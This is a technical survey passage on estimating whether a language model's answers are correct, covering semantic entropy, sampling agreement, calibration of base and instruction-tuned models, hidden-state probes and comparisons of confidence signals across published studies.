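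In their 2024 *Nature* study, Farquhar and colleagues weight each group by its probability. They tested this method on six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and simple mathematics. For each question, they drew ten samples at a temperature of 1 and used one more at 0.1 as the model's answer, which GPT-4 marked right or wrong.

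Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.687 for a probe on the last hidden state. The probe had only 400 training questions per dataset, so the comparison is limited evidence about probes. P(True) improved with model size, so it may trail semantic entropy by less on current models than on these from 2023.

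The main version of semantic entropy adds up the token probabilities of the texts in each group. The discrete version, given above, only counts answers, so it works on any chatbot. Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete version performed about as well as the main one. They also extended the method to biographies by scoring one claim at a time.

Later tests have partly supported these results. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) found that, among methods that need no training, agreement matched correctness better than token probabilities or stated confidence did. However, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's agreement scores on TriviaQA were generally too high. Ren and colleagues tested 13 agreement-based methods on medical diagnosis and found them unstable, which they attribute to some diagnoses being much more common than others. A model that falls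 back on a common diagnosis would repeat it in every sample, even when the patient has given little information.

### Why base models can be calibrated over meanings

A base model learns only to predict tokens, so it isn't obvious why the shares of its sampled meanings should match how often they are right. Nakkiran and colleagues trace this to the training loss. Take all questions on which the model gives its most likely meaning a probability of $c$, and suppose that meaning is right for a share $a$ of them. Now multiply the probability of every text with that meaning by $e^{\delta}$ and rescale so that the total is 1. The average log loss on the correct answers changes by

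$$\Delta L(\delta) = -a\delta + \ln\bigl(1 - c + c\,e^{\delta}\bigr)$$

The slope at $\delta = 0$ is $c - a$. If $c$ is 0.7 and $a$ is 0.6, lowering $\delta$ a little reduces the loss. The best value of $\delta$ is −0.44, which brings the confidence down to 0.6 and reduces the loss by 0.023 nats per question. Some change in $\delta$ will reduce the loss unless $c = a$. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any way of grouping texts, the model is calibrated on its most likely group exactly when no adjustment of this type lowers its loss.

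For the proof to show that real models are calibrated, training must have found all the improvements that are easy to learn, which is plausible but unproven, and this particular improvement must be one of the easy ones. A model writes one token at a time, so to make the meaning "1869" less likely, it has to change its probabilities from the first token onward. This means that before it writes anything, it needs information about how likely each meaning is. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network could make the adjustment if this information is available at every step.

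The argument therefore applies to models trained with log loss, on questions similar to their training data, when the model can predict its own answer in advance. TruthfulQA does not meet the condition on training data, because its questions target misconceptions that are common in ordinary text. The argument also covers only the most likely meaning, so in the 7-2-1 example it does not imply that answers with a share of 0.2, such as 1859, are right 20% of the time.

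#### The experiments

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of math problems and two of factual questions, and sampled 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1. In each prompt, they included five solved examples and asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning.

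Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. This held even for models with fewer than a billion parameters, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size, but they measured token probabilities on multiple-choice questions.

Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated and usually overconfident. Preference training maximizes a reward instead of minimizing log loss, so the argument for expecting calibration no longer applies, though the models could still be calibrated. In a series built on Mistral-7B, the base model and the supervised fine-tuned version, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than the version after DPO.

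The argument also fails for a different reason when a model reasons step by step. On a difficult mathematics problem, the model usually can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps. Base models that reasoned this way became underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest share of the samples. If 60% of the runs reach the right answer and the others make scattered mistakes, the agreement score is 0.6. That accurately estimates the chance that a single run is right, but it is far too low as a confidence score for the most common answer.

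Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition directly on GSM8K. They trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. The models whose answers were easy to predict also had low calibration errors. The training used only each model's own samples, so an operator could run the same check before collecting any correct answers. The evidence for this check comes from one dataset and one model family.

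### Wrong answers that do not change

If a model is calibrated over a set of questions, wrong answers with an agreement score near 1 must be rare in that set. This isn't guaranteed for instruction-tuned models. Tian and colleagues found that their agreement scores were poorly calibrated on TruthfulQA.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied self-consistent errors in nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. On SciQ and TriviaQA, errors that varied between samples became much less frequent as models grew. Self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of errors.

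They then tested four models separately on each type of error. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models and two datasets.

| | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy does so badly in the last column largely because of how the researchers chose the errors. If every wrong answer in a test has an entropy of 0, no right answer can have a lower one, and ties count half, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5. (Values slightly above 0.5 are possible if the entropy comes from a different set of samples.) The decline in the other two methods is more informative because neither uses agreement. It suggests that a model's probabilities are of little use for detecting these errors either.

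Rewording the question can reveal some errors that repeated sampling misses. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked each question in 30 paraphrases and varied the instructions and sampling settings. They separated errors that at least one variant corrected from errors that none did. For the median question with a correctable error, a Gemma model answered correctly in only 17% of paraphrases and a Llama model in only 13%. The existing detection methods they tested performed poorly on the errors that no variant corrected.

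Two groups of researchers use "confabulation" differently. Farquhar and colleagues use it for a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily from sample to sample. Kim and colleagues use it for an error that persists under every rewording. Agreement can still be low for these persistent errors, because a model can give a different wrong answer each time.

### Temperature and the number of samples

Sampling agreement depends on the temperature. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the first answer's expected share of the samples is 0.7 at a temperature of 1, 0.84 at 0.5 and 0.60 at 2. Near a temperature of zero, every answer gets a score close to 1. A threshold chosen at one temperature is therefore unsuitable for another. The calibration of base models also applies to sampling agreement only at a temperature of 1, where the samples follow the model's own probabilities.

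It is less clear how much temperature affects the ranking of answers. Kuhn and colleagues found that it could make a significant difference, because the samples must be varied but still accurate. Farquhar and colleagues, who mostly used newer chat models, did not find their method particularly sensitive to the sampling settings.

The number of samples limits the precision of the score. If an answer's true share is $p$, the standard error of the measured share is

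$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

For a true agreement rate of $p = 0.7$, the standard error of the measured rate is 0.14 with ten samples and 0.06 with fifty. Ten samples can separate a stable answer from a very unstable one, but not an agreement rate of 0.7 from one of 0.8. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than twenty samples were often enough for useful uncertainty estimates.

A small sample can also miss alternative answers. An answer with a probability of 0.1 is missing from all ten samples 35% of the time. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.95 appears in all 15 samples 46% of the time, so some of the errors that Tan and colleagues counted as self-consistent would probably vary in a larger sample.

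Scoring the largest group also introduces an upward bias. If two answers are equally likely, the larger group contains 62% of ten samples on average, although each answer's true share is 50%. A program can avoid this by separately generating the answer to be scored, then counting how many samples agree with it.

### Cost and cheaper variants

Sampling ten extra answers takes little computation if each is a short phrase, but much more if the model reasons first. At 5,000 tokens per response, ten samples add 50,000 tokens to a single question. Running them in parallel limits the delay but does not reduce the computation.

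Grouping the answers usually takes less computation than generating them. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but a program can compare each new answer with one member of each existing group, so with three groups each answer needs at most three comparisons. Kuhn and colleagues note that their small classifier compares two answers in less time than the main model takes to generate one token. The difference is smaller if a large judge model compares the answers.

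Some variants simplify the grouping but still need samples. Ni and colleagues only check whether each of 20 samples agrees with the model's most probable answer. *SelfCheck-Eval* avoids comparing meanings and instead counts how often the words of an answer occur in the samples. The estimated probability of a word $t$ is

$$\hat p(t) = \frac{\text{count}(t) + 1}{N + |V|}$$

where $N$ is the total number of words and $|V|$ the number of different ones. Rare words suggest an answer that the other samples do not support. The method also pools words with very similar meanings, but it ignores word order, so it can't tell "France defeated Prussia" from "Prussia defeated France".

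Semantically diverse generation, described in a 2024 paper, steers the model towards answers with different meanings to get more information from each sample. Steered samples don't occur in proportion to the model's own probabilities, so the share of samples with a given meaning can't be used directly as an agreement score.

A model can also be trained to predict how much sampled answers would agree. Ni and colleagues added a small trainable component that estimates agreement from the question alone, before the model answers. They then adjusted it on 1,000 questions with correctness labels and report about 98% of the performance they got from training on more than 560,000 labelled questions. New questions need no sampling, but the training used 20 samples for each of those 560,000 questions, or more than 11 million answers per model. The estimate also describes the model's ability to answer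 the question, not the correctness of a particular answer. Probes trained to predict semantic entropy also need sampling only during training.

### Agreement between different models

Repeated samples from one model share its misconceptions, which a second model may not have. Tan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Llama consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of them. For this pair, comparing the two models' answers would have exposed most of the errors that sampling Qwen alone missed.

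The figure comes from a single pair of models, the second five times the size of the first. Models trained on more similar data may share more errors. Disagreement also doesn't show which model is wrong, and a weak second model would lower confidence in many right answers. Tan and colleagues therefore have the second model read the first one's answer, and they train a probe on the resulting hidden states instead of comparing the two models' answers. Training the probe requires correctness labels.

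## Training a probe on hidden states

Most of the work of using a probe comes before the first real question, when someone grades a set of answers and trains the probe on them.

### The procedure

1. The model answers several hundred to several thousand questions.
2. A grading rule, test suite or judge model gives each answer a correctness label $y$, 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. The builder runs each text through the model and saves the hidden state $h$ at one layer and one token position.
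4. On part of the data, the builder fits a weight vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that the score $p$ predicts the label.
5. The builder repeats step 4 for other layers and keeps the one that does best on held-out questions.
6. The builder tests the chosen probe on questions that played no part in steps 4 and 5.

The score is

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

and the fit usually minimizes log loss plus a penalty on large weights:

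$$-\sum_i \bigl[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The penalty matters because a hidden state often has more numbers than there are marked answers. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a probe on about 355 programming tasks, each represented by 2,560 numbers. With so many numbers, some set of weights will fit almost any labels perfectly, even random ones, so accuracy on the training data doesn't show how well the probe will do on new answers.

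Choosing the layer on the test questions would also inflate the result, though sometimes only slightly. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that choosing it without the test questions changed their AUROC by no more than 0.001.

### Token, layer and type of classifier

The hidden state at the last token of the question can't depend on the answer, so a probe there estimates the model's ability to answer the question and gives every sampled answer the same score. A probe at the end of the answer can judge that answer, but the model has to write it first. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared the two positions on five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Waiting for the answer raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.09, depending on the subject, and took 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation.

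Most builders use the last token's state because only that state can draw on the whole text. Averaging over tokens makes the probe less sensitive to the wording at one position, but in a long answer it gives little weight to the few tokens that express the fact. Yang and colleagues take the last token of the question and average its states across layers, so they don't have to choose a layer.

Probes usually work best on middle and late layers. In the smallest model that Villuri and colleagues tested, the probe was close to chance through layer 4 and levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.95 by layer 16. Kale found the best calibration around layers 16 to 24, and often worse calibration in the final layers, which have to produce the next token.

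Nonlinear classifiers have added little. Kale got the best results with linear probes, and Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues reached the same conclusions with both kinds in *Masked by Consensus* (2026). A linear probe's success is also easier to interpret, because a nonlinear classifier can do more of the computation itself.

### Two early predictors

Kadavath and colleagues trained their P(IK) classifier on the model's success rate. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". On new questions from the same set, the 52-billion-parameter classifier had an AUROC of 0.864 and was very well calibrated.

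Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model along with the added output, so P(IK) isn't a probe in the strict sense. Fine-tuning can change the hidden states to suit the task, so a good result doesn't show that the original model already represented its chances of success. An operator also has to run the fine-tuned copy alongside the model that answers.

The classifier was trained only on bare questions, but adding text to the prompt changed its scores. It gave a P(IK) of 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The score rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

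Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, left the language model unchanged and trained a separate classifier on its hidden states. They labelled statements as true or false rather than marking the model's own answers. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), the classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, and Azaria and Mitchell tried five layers of two models with about 7 billion parameters each. They trained it on five topics at a time and tested it on a sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that the classifier, trained only on affirmative statements, did not work on negated ones, according to *Truth is Universal* (2024).

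### What the probe learns to predict

| Target | Training label | Samples per question | Needs known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of this answer | Right or wrong | One | Yes |
| Success rate on the question | Share of samples that are right | Many | Yes |
| Disagreement among samples | High or low semantic entropy | Many | No |

With enough data, a probe that sees only the question learns the same score from either of the first two targets, because the success rate $\mu$ is the score that minimizes expected log loss. More samples per question only make the labels less noisy. At $\mu = 0.7$, the standard error of the measured rate is 0.46 with one sample and 0.08 with thirty.

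Once the probe also sees the answer, predicting correctness is different from predicting the success rate on the question. A probe for correctness should then score a wrong answer near 0, even if the success rate is 0.7.

Yang and colleagues distinguish confidence in a response from confidence in a capability, and they trained their probes on success rates. TriviaQA questions that Olmo-3-7B got wrong in one sampled run had success rates anywhere between 0 and 1, so a single answer is weak evidence of the model's ability. They compared the probe with stated confidence and P(True), before and after recalibration. The probe had the lowest squared error on all seven test sets for Olmo and on five of seven for Qwen3-8B. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence did better than the probe on all seven.

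Their baseline, a random score between 0 and 1, is easy to beat. Its expected squared error on a question is $\tfrac{1}{12} + (\mu - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$, where $\mu$ is the target value for that question. Always answering 0.5 removes the first term, which lowers the error by about 0.083 on every test set. On GPQA with Qwen3-8B, the random score has an error of 0.211, so a constant 0.5 has an error of 0.128. The probe's error was 0.157, which is better than the random score but worse than the constant.

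#### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether sampled answers would disagree, in *Semantic Entropy Probes*. For each training question, they saved the hidden state from one answer generated with little randomness, then sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 1. They computed the semantic entropy of the ten and split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups, choosing the cut-off that minimized the variation in entropy within each group. They then trained a logistic regression to predict a question's group from the hidden state, which didn't require knowing the correct answers.

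The probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, and they did only slightly worse using the last token of the question. One of the best results, on the biomedical dataset BioASQ, was partly due to a shortcut. BioASQ contains many yes-no questions, which allow few answers with different meanings. Kossen and colleagues think that recognizing such questions was enough for a high AUROC with Llama-2-7B, even in early layers.

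On familiar tasks, these probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness, from 2.0 AUROC points worse to 2.8 points better. On unfamiliar tasks they did better for every model, leading by 10.5 points for Mistral-7B, 9.9 for Phi-3 Mini and 7.7 for Llama-2-7B on short answers, and by 6.2 for Llama-3-70B on full sentences. The smallest lead was 2.2 points, for Llama-2-70B. Methods that sampled ten answers still did better than these probes. The paper is inconsistent about how unfamiliar the tasks were. According to the main text, the probes were trained on one dataset and tested on the others, but according to a figure caption, they were trained on all but one.

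Kossen and colleagues suggest that disagreement among a model's sampled answers is easier to find in its hidden states than whether an answer matches an outside answer key, because disagreement is a property of the model. A correctness probe may also learn which subjects the model does badly on in one dataset, which doesn't help on another dataset.

Even a perfect semantic entropy probe would miss errors that the model repeats in every sample. The probe also estimates the probability of high entropy, not of an error, so its output still has to be recalibrated on some answers marked correct or incorrect before it can be used as a confidence score.

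### Predicting whether code will work

Software tests give unusually clear correctness labels. Di Cicco gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, and its first attempt passed the tests on 40.1% of the tasks. A probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, predicted which attempts would pass with an AUROC of 0.881.

On its own, this number doesn't show that the hidden state contains information about the model's chances of success. Harder tasks may take longer to describe, and a hidden state can easily encode prompt length. A classifier given only the number of prompt tokens, $n$, reached 0.657, so prompt length could explain part of the probe's success.

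To remove that part, Di Cicco predicted each number $h_j$ in the hidden state from the prompt length and kept only the remainder:

$$h_j' = h_j - (\alpha_j + \beta_j n)$$

He fitted $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ on the training tasks only. The probe still reached 0.842. The subtraction removes only linear effects of length. However, three nonlinear classifiers given only length did no better than 0.657, so length can't explain most of the result.

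Other surface features might explain the probe's performance. The tasks come in easy, medium and hard tiers, and a baseline that used the tier would have been a stricter test. Di Cicco also capped each attempt at 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly predict which solutions would exceed that limit. The reported uncertainty of ±0.008 reflects variation across different splits of the same 444 tasks, so it understates the uncertainty for new tasks.

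### What a probe measures

#### The difficulty of the question

Much of a probe's success across questions comes from telling easy questions from hard ones. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used hidden states from before the answer to predict how hard people find a problem and how often the model solves it. The rank correlation was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found a similar gap, with a correlation of 0.88 for human difficulty ratings of competition problems and 0.58 for GSM8K difficulty ratings derived from language models' results. Success rates from a limited number of attempts are noisy, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

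A probe can score well partly by detecting whether a problem is easy or hard. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, probed two 8-billion-parameter models after the first four tokens of their reasoning on mathematics problems and reported an average AUROC of 0.84. Half of the problems were easy and half hard, and Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. At these rates, a scorer that knew only whether a problem was easy or hard would have an AUROC of 0.77 for that model. Within the two groups, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.77 and 0.72. It therefore picked up more than the two-level label, but much less than 0.84 suggests. David also stopped the reasoning at 512 tokens, so the probe may have partly predicted how long the reasoning would be.

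Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question ensures that a probe can't succeed just by detecting how hard the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a study of models that run the same layers repeatedly, compared such attempts before they stated an answer. A probe using hidden states, token probabilities and question features picked the right attempt in 69% of 73 held-out pairs. A simple classifier using word counts from the same 48 tokens of text picked it in 75%. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the hidden states contained information the text did not.

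#### The model's own chances of being right

If a probe measures something specific to one model, it should work better on that model's hidden states than on another's. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. On trivia questions that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On questions that only B got right, A's average was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. Each classifier gave higher scores to the questions its own model could answer, but only by 5 to 7 percentage points on average.

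Ashuach and colleagues used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict whether each model would answer correctly, using its own hidden states, those of the other two models, or those of a text-embedding model. All the hidden states came from before any answer was generated. On the full test sets, probes trained on another model's hidden states generally worked about as well as probes trained on the model's own. Little can be concluded from this result alone, because the models were right or wrong together on 75 to 80% of questions, so a signal that predicts one model's success also predicts another's.

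They then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% over the other model's in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but they had no advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage grew from the early-to-middle layers onward, which fits the idea that the probe detects whether the model has retrieved the fact. The size of the advantage may be exaggerated, because one model's success on these questions always means the other's failure, so a probe on the other model's states is misled by any information they contain about that model's own success.

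*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, not whether what it recalls is true. Ashuach and colleagues describe work in which wrong answers based on incorrect stored knowledge produced the same internal patterns as right answers. If so, a probe would miss a misconception that the model recalls as easily as a fact.

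The training design also affects what a probe measures. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, separated wrong solutions that a single step had made unrecoverable from those that another attempt could have corrected. For Qwen3-8B, a probe trained on final correctness gave the unrecoverable solution the higher score in 76% of pairs. A second probe on the same layers, trained with different labels and on a different schedule, did so in 40%. The first probe detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81, and a classifier using eleven text features reached 0.77.

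#### Facts the model holds but does not state

*Inside-Out* (2025) gives the clearest evidence that models hold facts they don't express. Researchers sampled 1,000 answers per question and trained a probe to score candidate answers from the model's hidden states. In 9% of the questions, the true answer scored higher than every wrong candidate, even though it never appeared in the samples. The probe had to be given the true answer, so this shows recognition rather than recall. Some of these cases may also be luck, since a random score puts the true answer above $n$ wrong ones with probability $1/(n+1)$.

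A probe can also appear to find hidden knowledge that is already in the token probabilities. Villuri and colleagues asked a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe trained on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. But the difference between the model's logits for "yes" and "no" gave an AUROC of 0.887 without any probe training.

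The model had ranked the conclusions well, but its logits favoured "yes" so strongly that it always answered "yes". Changing only the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's lead over the logits shrank to 0.008. For questions like these, a probe adds little for someone who can read the token probabilities, but someone who sees only the text would miss the information.

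Villuri and colleagues also included a task that the model mostly couldn't do, following a long series of moves on a grid. The probe reached only 0.58 there, so it did not produce an answer of its own from the hidden states. On short paths, the probe reached 0.70 and the logits 0.59, so in that case the hidden states held more information than the output.

These results suggest that a probe run before the model answers mostly measures how difficult the question is, and also picks up a small signal of whether this model can retrieve the fact. The evidence that models have knowledge only a probe can detect is weaker, because experiments comparing probes with token probabilities often find a small gap between them.

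### Predicting later confidence before the model answers

A probe after the answer usually works better, but the operator may want a score before paying for a long response. Kale trains an early probe to imitate a late one, a method called future confidence distillation. A correctness probe on the hidden state after the answer first gives each training example a score $t_i$. A second, linear predictor $D$ then learns to produce that score from the hidden state before the answer:

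$$\sum_i \bigl(D(h_{\text{pre},i}) - t_i\bigr)^2$$

Only the second predictor runs when the operator uses the method. It predicts the late probe's score, which may differ from the confidence the model would state.

The table gives the average AUROC for the five open models.

| | Early probe | Early probe trained by distillation | Late probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
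| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

Distillation closes 58%, 72% and 53% of the gap, calculated from these averages. The paper reports 66%, 59% and 32%, perhaps because it averages the percentages for individual models. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.161 to 0.133, while the late probe's ECE was 0.104.

Distillation can't add information that the early hidden state lacks. If the late probe is accurate and its hidden state retains what was relevant in the early one, the average of $t_i$ for a given early state equals the average correctness, so training on $t_i$ or on correctness labels pushes the predictor toward the same score. Distillation's likely advantage is less noise, because a target of 0.6 gives the predictor more information than a single label of 0 or 1.

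Distillation should help most when training data are scarce, and Kale reports that it beat direct training with as few as 25 examples. But distillation had an advantage in this comparison, because the late probe that supplied its targets had learned from the full training set of roughly 1,000 marked answers, while the directly trained probe had only 25. An operator who has marked only 25 answers can't expect the same gain. The distilled predictors also did much worse when Kale moved them from one subject to another, such as from factual questions to mathematics.

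## Comparing the four signals on the same answers

Published comparisons of the signals contradict each other. Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than sampling agreement, while Müller and colleagues, in a benchmark of 685,000 responses, found agreement the best calibrated. Part of the conflict comes from how researchers run the comparisons. If the prompt that asks for a confidence score also changes the answer, two scores may differ only because the answers differ. Scoring the same answers in several ways avoids this, but the ranking can still depend on the measure, the prompt and the number of distinct values a method can give.

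### Three signals on 842 questions

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared stated confidence, a probe and sampling agreement on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They registered their hypotheses and pass criteria in advance. Each model answered 500 questions from each of six sets, three factual and three mathematical.

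For stated confidence, the model chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", each with a fixed probability. Agreement was measured across ten samples at a temperature of 0.8. The probe was a semantic entropy probe on the last token of the prompt, with the median entropy as its cut-off. Ghosh and colleagues then recalibrated the signals separately for each combination of model and question set. They had all three signals for 842 test questions, 28% of which the models answered correctly.

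| | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the best ECE and the worst Brier score. Always giving 0.28 would produce a Brier score of 0.202, which stated confidence improves on by 15%, the probe by 25% and agreement by 28%. In nine of the ten combinations that supplied these questions, recalibrated stated confidence never rose above 0.5. It stayed close to the models' average accuracy, which explains its low ECE. The ECE gap between stated confidence and the probe also nearly disappears with ten bins.

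The recalibration probably makes all three signals look more informative than they are. If a signal carries no information, recalibration turns it into the average accuracy for that model and question set. Those averages differ, so the pooled scores would still have some resolution. The rank correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.086 before recalibration to 0.83 afterwards, mostly because some combinations of model and question set are harder than others.

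The models' stated confidence also depended on the format of the request. Besides the five labels, Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100 and for a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. They had required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between every two formats. The correlations were 0.13 for numbers and labels, −0.07 for numbers and choices, and 0.25 for labels and choices. One reason is that 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation to compare. The models also passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90, even though answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever confidence is above two thirds.

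A simple classifier that saw only which words the question contained served as a baseline for the probe. Ghosh and colleagues looked for the earliest depth at which the probe reached an AUROC of 0.65 and held it at the next depth they tested. On factual questions, the probe at that depth did not beat the classifier in 9 of 11 cases. Its success there may therefore come from recognizing types of question on which the model's answers tend to vary. At its best depth, the probe beat the classifier in all 11 cases, by 0.04 to 0.13, although picking the best of 21 depths gives it an advantage.

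The probe learned to predict disagreement, so the audit doesn't show how a probe trained on correctness would compare. The audit covers one model family up to 7 billion parameters, and the matched questions come from only 10 of its 30 combinations of model and question set. Agreement beats the probe by only 0.006 in Brier score, and Ghosh and colleagues say sampling takes about ten times as much computation as a single answer.

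### The prompt in front of the answer

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared token probabilities with stated confidence and found that the better signal can depend on the text before the answer. They tested five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, for a total of 20 settings. Using the prompt from Tian and colleagues, they had each model give an answer and estimate the probability that it was correct in one response. They then varied only the text before the answer, keeping the answer, stated confidence and correctness label fixed, and computed the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities for each version.

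When computed after a bare question, this token score had an average AUROC of 0.568, well below the 0.702 of stated confidence. When computed in the prompt that had produced the answer, its average rose to 0.757, and it ranked answers better there than after the bare question in all 20 settings. Which of the two signals had the higher AUROC depended on the prompt in 13 settings. In 8 of those, the 95% intervals supported a winner in both prompts.

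The token score's average ECE was almost the same with both prompts, 0.309 and 0.308, but the errors went in opposite directions. After a bare question, the score averaged 0.149 and was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings. With the original prompt, it averaged 0.732 and was above the model's accuracy in all 20. An operator who chose a threshold with one prompt and used it with the other would accept far too many answers or far too few.

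Most of the change came from asking for a short guess. When Kim and Kang added only that request to the question, the AUROC rose from 0.549 to 0.722. Also asking for a probability had little effect on the ranking. This is probably because a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so a two-word answer gets a low probability whether it is right or wrong. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation. Every multiple-choice prompt already asked for a single letter, and the AUROC changed by only 0.043 on average, without changing which signal had the higher AUROC. On free-text questions, the effect was at least as large in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, as in the main five.

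Scoring answers in the original prompt also favours the answer the model wrote under that prompt. Kim and Kang had each model answer the questions again under a different prompt. The two answers had nearly the same token score when placed after the question alone, but in the original prompt the first answer scored 0.187 higher on average. A threshold based on a model's own answers is therefore unsuitable for checking answers from other sources.

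Stated confidence has a similar weakness when a model rates an answer that researchers supply. On TriviaQA, models gave a correct answer 0.114 more confidence when it appeared in the dataset's standard form than as the first accepted alternative. Across all four datasets, a correct answer got only 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. Xia and colleagues found that scores from methods with good calibration or discrimination often changed when the prompt was reworded or failed to change when the answer had a different meaning.

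Kim and Kang's checklist asks researchers who compare the two signals to report:

- the prompt and sampling settings that produced the answer
- whether the token score and the correctness label both refer to the model's own answer
- the full text in front of the answer when the program reads its token probabilities, including the markers of the chat format
- the formula that combines the token probabilities
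- the rule for marking answers right or wrong, and the answer format
- a ranking measure such as AUROC next to ECE, and the way they estimate ECE
- confidence intervals for the difference between the signals
- the source and exact wording of any supplied answer that the model rates

Changing how ECE was estimated moved the gap between the signals by at most 0.027 on average. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer moved it by 0.181 when the token score came from a bare question, but by only 0.005 in the original prompt. The stricter rule lowered accuracy. With a bare question, this brought accuracy closer to the low token scores and further from the high stated estimates. In the original prompt, both signals were already too high, so both became less calibrated by about the same amount.

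### Differences in accuracy

A more accurate model can get a lower ECE than another model even if both express confidence in the same way. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$ and is right with frequency $a$, so its ECE is $|a-q|$. If two models always state 0.95 and have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6, their ECEs are 0.05 and 0.35. In 40 comparisons between real models, the difference in accuracy correlated at −0.67 with the difference in ECE.

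One remedy is to reweight the better model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. With accuracies $a_A > a_B$, each right answer from model A gets a weight of $a_B/a_A$ and each wrong one $(1-a_B)/(1-a_A)$. In the example, the weights are 0.67 and 4, and both models end up with an ECE of 0.35. Another is to keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. A third is to have both models score the same pool of answers. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared small models with large ones, these controls changed which model looked better calibrated in up to 53% of cases, depending on the control and the confidence method. When they compared models with and without reasoning, the result changed in up to 65% of cases.

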